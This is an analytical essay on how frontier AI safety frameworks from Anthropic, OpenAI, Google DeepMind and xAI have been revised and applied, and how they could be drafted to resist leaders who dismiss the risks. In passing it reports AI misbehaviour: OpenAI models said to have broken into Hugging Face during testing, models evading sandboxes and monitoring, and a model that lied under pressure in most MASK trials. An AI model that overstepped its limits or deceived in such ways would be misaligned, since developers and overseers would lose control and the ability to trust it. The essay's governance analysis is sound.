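# Designing frontier safety frameworks that survive administration by people who dismiss the risks

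## What a frontier safety framework is and what it would mean for one to survive

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that an AI company publishes for its own frontier models, meaning those at the leading edge of capability. In it the company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for, what protections it will add if a model has them, and when it will hold a model back. These frameworks address large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

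Most of the people who apply these rules also run the company. They weigh the test results, decide what unclear clauses mean, and choose when to change the text. A framework can therefore work tolerably for years under leaders who worry about the risks, then stop working soon after they leave. The design problem is to write one that still does something useful when the person in charge thinks the risks are imaginary.

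### The parts of a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Five parts of these frameworks matter most for who controls what.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI has two levels for each kind of danger. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

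Evaluations are tests of how close a model is to a threshold. Companies typically run them during training, before release and after release.

One kind of safeguard limits what users can get out of a model, by training it to refuse, filtering requests, or restricting who has access. The other protects the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, because a thief who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its refusals.

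Someone then has to decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. The officer also makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means.

The last part is the amendment rule. The same two people propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders that helps choose directors. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic's changelog lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026.

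By METR's count, all twelve frameworks include a provision that lets the company update its rules. Only nine state conditions for halting a deployment, and only eight state conditions for halting development.

### One commitment, from test result to release

The core of most frameworks is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place or not proceed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example on chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

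The "if" in his example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education but no deep expertise, and can spend around $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

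The direct way for a company to check whether a new model meets the "if" condition would be to give some novices the model and others only textbooks and a search engine, then see how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, because a success would be a released weapon, so testers use substitutes. Some have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty, which is expensive. Cheaper tests, which Karnofsky described as the most common at the time, check whether the model can answer biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real job.

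An easy test is useful for ruling out a dangerous ability. A model that fails questions any competent adviser could answer can hardly guide a novice through the whole process. But a poor score counts only if the testers tried hard to get the best out of the model, with skilled prompting, extra training and access to tools. A good score is much less conclusive, because the model may have the dangerous ability or may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards introduced when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

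Once a model is inside the buffer, the company has to show that its protections work. It trains the model to refuse, monitors for harmful requests and tightens security around the weights. Then a red team, people whose job is to defeat the protections, tries to extract the dangerous advice. The release can go ahead if the red team fails; otherwise, the company repairs the protections or holds the model back. In Karnofsky's version, a company that cannot meet the standard should not even store such a model.

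Something close to this has happened. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Several companies added safeguards to new models that year for similar reasons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

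The response to an inconclusive test depends heavily on who reads the results. Leaders who took the danger seriously saw such a test as reason enough to act, but someone who thought the danger fanciful could look at the same scores and conclude that nobody had proved anything.

The compromise that makes these commitments attractive has a related weakness. Karnofsky presents it as one a sceptic can accept, because people who expect the dangerous ability soon get safeguards soon, while people who think it will never arrive expect to do little more than some testing. This works while the tests show no sign of the ability. Once they do, sceptics face substantial safeguards under commitments they accepted on the understanding that almost nothing would be required of them.

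### From one policy to a dozen

Anthropic published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It followed the spirit of a design that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were then developing. In May 2024, sixteen companies at an AI summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks, and four more signed up later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Lawmakers have since begun to require frameworks by law, with a California statute in force from January 2026 and a New York one due a year later.

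Signatories to the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, with input from their home governments where appropriate, and to state in advance what they would do when a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as the UK government put it when announcing the deal. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. The companies promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty signatories did not.

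That failure was easy to spot because anyone can check whether a document exists. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company follows the document it published.

### Who might come to run it

An unsympathetic administrator is a person or group with power over a framework who thinks the risks it addresses are unreal or negligible. This could be a chief executive, a majority of the board, or the officer who signs off on releases. People come to dismiss the risks for quite different reasons, and a drafter needs to distinguish three of them.

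The disbeliever sincerely thinks the danger is a fantasy, and so sees the framework as a waste of effort and getting rid of it as a service to the company. There is a fairly exact parallel in American government. Mick Mulvaney had sponsored legislation to abolish the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that polices lenders, before President Trump put him in charge of it in late 2017. *Administrative Sabotage* (2022), by the law professor David Noll, describes how Mulvaney then requested no money for the bureau's operations, withdrew or delayed major rules, and had the bureau support a constitutional challenge to its own structure. Noll distinguishes this from laziness and industry influence because the official intends to kill the programme.

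The self-interested administrator may have no settled view of the risks. This person cares about revenue, the share price or personal standing, and follows the framework when doing so serves those interests. David Hume's advice to design institutions as if every official were a knave applies to this kind of administrator. Self-interest can also lead to caution. When OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe thought the company was acting in its own interest and welcomed that, since nobody should want to depend on enlightened leadership for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Saxe's remark in a newsletter that August, gave OpenAI's leaders some credit for understanding the danger, but thought they paused mainly because the models were misaligned, the oversight was inadequate and the company had little choice.

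The racer believes the danger is real but sets the rules aside because a less careful rival is about to build the same thing. Anthropic's current policy contains a measured version of this argument. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research at the frontier. For that reason, the company declines to commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for the industry. Developers can also rush with less thought. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research distinguishes a "rushed reasonable developer" from a "rushed unreasonable" one. He imagines a company of the second kind that pays lip service to AI risk while ten employees do what they can on a small budget.

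All of them can arise in ordinary ways. A founder leaves, and the board picks a successor who never shared the founder's worries. Or a larger firm buys the developer and installs managers who didn't help write the framework and see it as one more inherited policy. Investors can put pressure on existing leaders, making it harder for them to delay a release. Existing leaders can also change their minds. Several years of alarming test results without a catastrophe might persuade a worried executive that the risks were overstated, and one strong release from a competitor might turn the same executive into a racer.

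The differences matter once a drafter starts choosing penalties. As a rough model, an administrator will follow an inconvenient rule when

G < pF + qL

Here G is the gain from ignoring the rule, p is the chance that somebody catches the breach, and F is the loss from getting caught. In the last term, q is the administrator's own estimate of how much ignoring the rule adds to the chance of a catastrophe, and L is the loss the administrator would suffer from that catastrophe.

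For a self-interested administrator who allows that the danger might be real, both terms on the right matter, so liability for eventual harm has some deterrent effect. The disbeliever sets q at zero, so no threat of damages after a disaster will deter them, however large. Only pF, the penalty for the breach itself, still counts, because it applies whether or not anybody gets hurt. Even this may be weaker than it looks, because people with convictions will sometimes accept a loss to act on them. Noll notes an influential school of thought that government agencies try to maximise their budgets, yet Mulvaney asked for a budget of zero.

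The racer also ends up with a q close to zero, but for a different reason. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, holding back one's own model prevents almost no harm. This is the marginal risk argument, and it explains why someone who is very frightened of AI can treat a framework much as a disbeliever would. Unlike the disbeliever, the racer already accepts the danger, so more evidence of it will not help, but rules that also bind rivals might.

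### Binding, visible failure and the outcome to avoid

Under any of these people, a framework can turn out acceptably in two ways. It can bind, meaning that the release is delayed against the administrator's wishes, because somebody else can stop it or because the consequences of breaking the rule are too severe. It can also fail visibly, meaning that the administrator breaks or abandons it and outsiders can detect this soon afterwards without the administrator's cooperation.

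Visible failure does not protect anyone by itself, because the developer still releases the model. Its value depends on how other people respond. Employees can object or resign, customers can leave, and a regulator with the right powers can open a case.

The outcome to avoid is a framework that stays on the company's website while nobody follows it. *Structural Deregulation* (2021), by Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, describes how this happens in government. Repealing a rule is relatively transparent, open to challenge in court, and fairly easy for the next administration to reverse. An administration can instead weaken the agency itself by leaving posts empty, reducing experts' influence and moving money elsewhere, and the damage builds up largely out of view. An AI company could do the same without changing the published text, by leaving the safety officer's job vacant, cutting the testers'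 computing budget, or giving them three days instead of three weeks.

Openly repealing a framework is better than hollowing it out unnoticed, because people can only object to changes they know about. When Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause development from its RSP in February 2026, METR's policy director could object publicly that danger might now increase gradually. A hollow framework may even be worse than none, because outsiders may think someone is managing the risks. One participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a forum debate about the first RSP, worried that the policy might get people "off of Anthropic's back" and then never materialise.

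The same participant saw a difficulty with making frameworks hard to retract. A framework can describe what a company expects to do or bind the company to do it, and leaders who know they can't take a promise back may avoid promising anything substantial. The other participant replied that making safety rules harder to weaken was mostly a benefit. Both points about incentives seem right to me, so a drafter has reasons both for and against making commitments hard to retract.

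The design work therefore starts with the record of how companies have rewritten their frameworks and what happened when a rule conflicted with a release. That record helps the drafter judge how bad an administrator to assume, and what drawbacks that assumption has if the administrator turns out to be decent. The drafter then writes the thresholds and duties, followed by the power to stop a release, and finally the terms for amendments and waivers. Because the text alone can't ensure compliance, the drafter must also choose outside checkers, give outsiders legal powers, and make any abandonment of the framework visible in case the other safeguards fail. The drafter can then test the finished draft by imagining what a hostile successor would do with each clause.

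## How companies have rewritten their own frameworks

Anthropic's RSP has the best-documented revision history of any framework. Anthropic (2026) keeps the old versions on its policy page and provides marked-up comparisons for most of the smaller revisions.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with safeguards tied to levels of capability |
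| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | General requirements in place of several fixed numbers; broader escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Implied pause dropped; Risk Reports and Roadmap added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated |
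| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Still the current version on 2 December 2026 |

### From numbers to judgment

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, ASL-3 was stricter, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the central commitment was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

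The policy also set a three-month limit between rounds of testing, 1 percent of compute for drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold buffer of further scaling between a tested model and a threshold. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and replaced the other two figures with general requirements, such as matching the "expected efforts of potential adversaries". Anthropic explained in the changelog that the three-month limit had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and that the science was not yet advanced enough to set a precise buffer.

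Anthropic had also recently missed some of these targets. In a review of its first year under the framework, it disclosed that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out the model's abilities, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

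Anthropic volunteered these small lapses, but it responded to a missed deadline by setting a longer one. The numbers made the lapses easy to identify. Anyone with the dates can tell that a test was three days late, but people can argue indefinitely about whether testers matched the efforts of a potential adversary.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy mostly added detail, including a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the current one. Anthropic recorded this in the policy's changelog, saying the promise would add unnecessary complexity. In the summary on its website, it mentioned only the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

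In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic changed a footnote to narrow the range of attackers the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, a more likely route to that than theft by an employee.

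That argument is reasonable in itself, but the revision took effect in the same month that Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections. An administrator who wanted to meet a security standard with little effort could likewise redefine which attackers it covers shortly before it applied.

### How the exception became the default

The RSP has always had an escape clause for relaxing its commitments because of what competitors do. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and where AI would help with the defence.

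Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the framework's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This did not require an emergency or a bad actor. If Anthropic did so, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

Before version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with more modest safeguards and promises stronger ones if rivals also adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

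Under the older versions, the strict rule stayed in force when Anthropic lacked evidence about its competitors, but under version 3.0 it does not take effect without that evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in the text that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold and will have to use its best judgment.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

The largest removal was Anthropic's implied commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable, but version 3.0 no longer contains that language. Version 3.0 also moved protection of model weights from theft by state-level attackers into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

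Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Crossing the threshold also no longer binds Anthropic to write an affirmative case. Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

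Anthropic kept its existing protections. It committed to keep its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors did. It also retained the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures.

The main addition was the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its public models and from internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the marginal risk argument (that other developers' models already pose the danger), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model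 above the new AI research threshold and the public version omits important information.

Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that are explicitly not hard commitments, and give public updates on whether it has met them. The first roadmap's goals included a complete set of records of AI development inside the company and research into unusual ways of securing the model weights.

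Three promises depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying as needed.
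- If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The changelog entry for these changes is two sentences long, and the second links to a separate announcement. Earlier, much smaller revisions have more detailed entries.

### The argument over the pause

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the development of version 3.0. His argument starts from the collective action problem described in the policy, in which a careful developer who stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. He also expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look alarmist, while its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity and find it easier to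 raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky also saw no way to build the next set of safeguards in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. Staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing within two years. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

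The most important argument for a drafter is that requirements a company cannot meet can bias how it interprets its test results. If declaring a threshold crossed obliges a company to build something it cannot build, the company can either stop or conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold. When the results are ambiguous, it can reach the second conclusion in good faith, and the more burdensome the consequences of a crossing, the more attractive that conclusion becomes. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy was distorting its risk assessments in this way.

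Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished.

Karnofsky did think the old policy had worked in one area. It had pushed many parts of the company to cooperate on making its models hard to jailbreak for weapons work, which he doubts they would have done otherwise. He thought this worked because the target was ambitious but achievable, and he wanted the Roadmap to consist of goals like that.

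Critics objected first that Anthropic had broken a promise. One, who had questioned Anthropic employees about the company's intentions over several years, recalled them saying more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had never considered a voluntary pause a main purpose of such policies, that his own writing had included escape clauses, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He did wish the original RSP had sounded less like a unilateral commitment.

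Both sides may be remembering correctly. The text had an exception from the start, which people speaking for the company in private apparently left out. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change but still conclude that the company gave the impression of a binding pause and failed to correct it.

The critics' other objection applies to any voluntary framework. If leaders can rewrite a commitment when they decide that pausing is a bad idea, then a pause always depended on their agreement. Karnofsky answered that revision was far from easy, since he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took a year. That is evidence of friction, but much of the friction presumably came from colleagues who cared about the decision, and a chief executive who dismissed the risks could replace them or stop consulting them.

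Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. But they had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

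Williams and Freund's preference for honesty is persuasive when the alternative is a promise that leaders would quietly evade, but less so when breaking the promise would cause a public scandal, because the prospect of scandal is a deterrent. Williams and Freund accept this too, and expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release anyway to provoke much less reaction than a broken pledge.

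### After February 2026

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework clarified that AI would cross the AI research threshold by doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, rather than the productivity of researchers. This is probably the harder condition to meet, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the substance. The same version made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

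Version 3.2 strengthened outside control by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external review of a Risk Report and giving it a say in choosing the reviewers. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also listed changes to the two thresholds, the scope of redactions and the dates each report covers, all made since the previous report.

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current in December, so the text did not change again after July, but the Roadmap did. In October the company removed a goal that it had completed nearly three months early. The goal was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks that could match all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the goal's original wording and target date, so readers can check a claim of success against what the company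 first promised.

Anthropic later said it had met the AI research threshold it had rewritten. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

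This case gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about the tests. No automatic pause was attached to the threshold, and Anthropic declared it crossed early, based on a forecast, when it could have waited for clearer results. But this is only one case, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such things.

At the end of the month, Anthropic still delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also held back other new models because its misuse filters were not good enough.

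Anthropic still paused after removing the implied pause from its framework. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive. He also wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. These are the choices of a leader who believes in the danger, and a successor could choose differently without amending the framework.

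### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revision included an escape clause much like the one in Anthropic's version 2.0. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Public acknowledgment is the most useful of these conditions against an unsympathetic administrator, because if the company weakened its safeguards without announcing it, outsiders who later found out could at least see that it had breached the framework.

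The list of changes that OpenAI published with the revision was incomplete. It did not mention that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests for fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions with extra training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, knew the old text well enough to notice the deletion.

A second rewrite began under much more pressure. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Weeks earlier, one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considered the framework unsuited to the systems it was building.

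The first concrete change tightened the rules. OpenAI made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost. OpenAI had not used such monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

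The old thresholds remained in use in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level under the Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from training to deployment, including sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research and close monitoring of models used internally.

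Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In a February 2025 revision, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. It warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. If a rival's model already made the same scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet this threshold, without needing an escape clause.

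### The same powers in other hands

People who took the risks seriously made most of these revisions, which tightened rules as well as loosening them. Frequent rewriting is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, but it does show which powers a successor who took the risks less seriously would inherit.

Someone who dismissed the risks and took over Anthropic under version 2.2 of its policy could have avoided a pause in a few ways. They could have amended the policy, which the company has to do in public. They could have invoked the escape clause, which came with an awkward duty to lobby the government for regulation. The easiest way would have been to find that no model had crossed a threshold. If Karnofsky is right that even people who believed in the risks felt pressure to reach that finding, the old policy protected less against a disbeliever than its defenders supposed.

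The same person would need to do even less to evade version 3.0. People would notice if the Risk Reports stopped, but Karnofsky accepts that the text does little to ensure their quality. The Roadmap could consist of easy goals that the company then meets. The promises to match careful competitors would apply only if there were strong evidence, which the company would have no wish to find, and outside review would become mandatory only once the company concluded that a model was capable enough to need it. Version 3.2 later added one obstacle, the trust's power to request a review, but that depends on trustees who are willing to use it. None of these evasions would require an amendment, so the changelog would not record them.

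Karnofsky does not think a framework should aim to improve a company where nobody values safety. Rules for such a company would have to be detailed, and he thinks nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write them without also forcing bad decisions on careful companies. He relies instead on each company having some people who take the policy seriously, and on outside pressure to hire them.

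Anthropic's remaining assurance about stopping also depends on what the company believes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A chief executive who thought the risks imaginary could sincerely repeat that promise and never have to act on it.

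## What happened when a rule stood in the way of a release

A company can also leave its framework unchanged and release the model anyway. OpenAI, Google and xAI each appear to have done this between August 2025 and February 2026, and each had an explanation. For someone drafting a framework, whether these explanations were sincere matters less than whether a successor who dismissed the risks could reuse them.

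### OpenAI and the "ambiguous" clause

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its framework.

The rule that caused the trouble is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each danger, the table lists a capability threshold, the harm that could follow, and the safeguards the company must have. At the High level for cybersecurity, these include safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column has no further condition, but in the neighbouring column OpenAI describes how such a model might get around sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

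OpenAI put misuse safeguards in place for the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex but did not claim to meet the misalignment standard. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a system that monitored internal use after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this system would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It added in a note that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to the note, OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

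The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the new California law that requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy. Its internal Safety Advisory Group shared that judgment, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

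The text supports the critics, though perhaps not as clearly as Calvin thought. In April 2025 an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High cybersecurity model, but qualified this with "probably". At least one careful reader had therefore seen some doubt ten months before the release. OpenAI could have settled the question in that time, but it announced its answer only when it released the model.

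The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model completed 80 percent of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it still making discoveries after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate set from the security firm Irregular.

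OpenAI also treated uncertainty in opposite ways in the same report. It could not be sure that the model was High for cybersecurity, so it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution. It could not rule out long-range autonomy either, but it treated the absence of evidence for it as a reason not to apply safeguards. An administrator who wanted to avoid a safeguard could do the same, and could put off building a better test for as long as the result might be inconvenient.

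The dispute returned in July after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Johnston and Calvin also thought the models met the framework's Critical threshold. But Johnston saw room for argument here too. One version of the threshold requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and OpenAI could argue that the attack had not involved the most severe kind. The company did not answer the question directly and pointed to a review it was conducting.

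At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Other passages require the safeguards to be in place during development, but a hostile reader could rely on this clause alone and resume work once somebody had written the specification.

### Google's new model under an old name

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company assesses severe risks when it first releases a new frontier model, and again for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It can skip steps where an earlier assessment is "still appropriate".

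On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer about each problem. The upgrade scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote on the group's behalf, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run further evaluations and that they showed the launch was safe.

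Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) reports that the upgraded Deep Think had served as its technical foundation. That suggests users had spent the week with a new model while Google referred people who asked questions to the tests of an old one.

Comparing the scores is slightly unfair to Google, because Deep Think gets more computing time for each problem. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent in its ordinary mode, so most of the improvement came from the underlying model. An improvement of that size seems clearly to count as a material increase.

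The release probably did no harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the document that accompanied the later model, reports a full evaluation that concentrated on Deep Think mode and found no critical capability level reached. Google may well have had much of this evidence before the first launch, but outsiders could not know that, and the company could have given the same answer if nobody had run any tests.

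Google revised its framework in April. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes a new step, the "material capability change assessment", for deciding whether a new version has improved enough to matter. A defined step is easier to ask about than a general intention, although Google still makes that decision.

### xAI and the 50 percent limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the clearest rule of the three. It used a benchmark called MASK, in which testers first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it treats as true, then put it under pressure to answer falsely and count how often it lies. Under the framework that xAI published in August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time.

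One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do.

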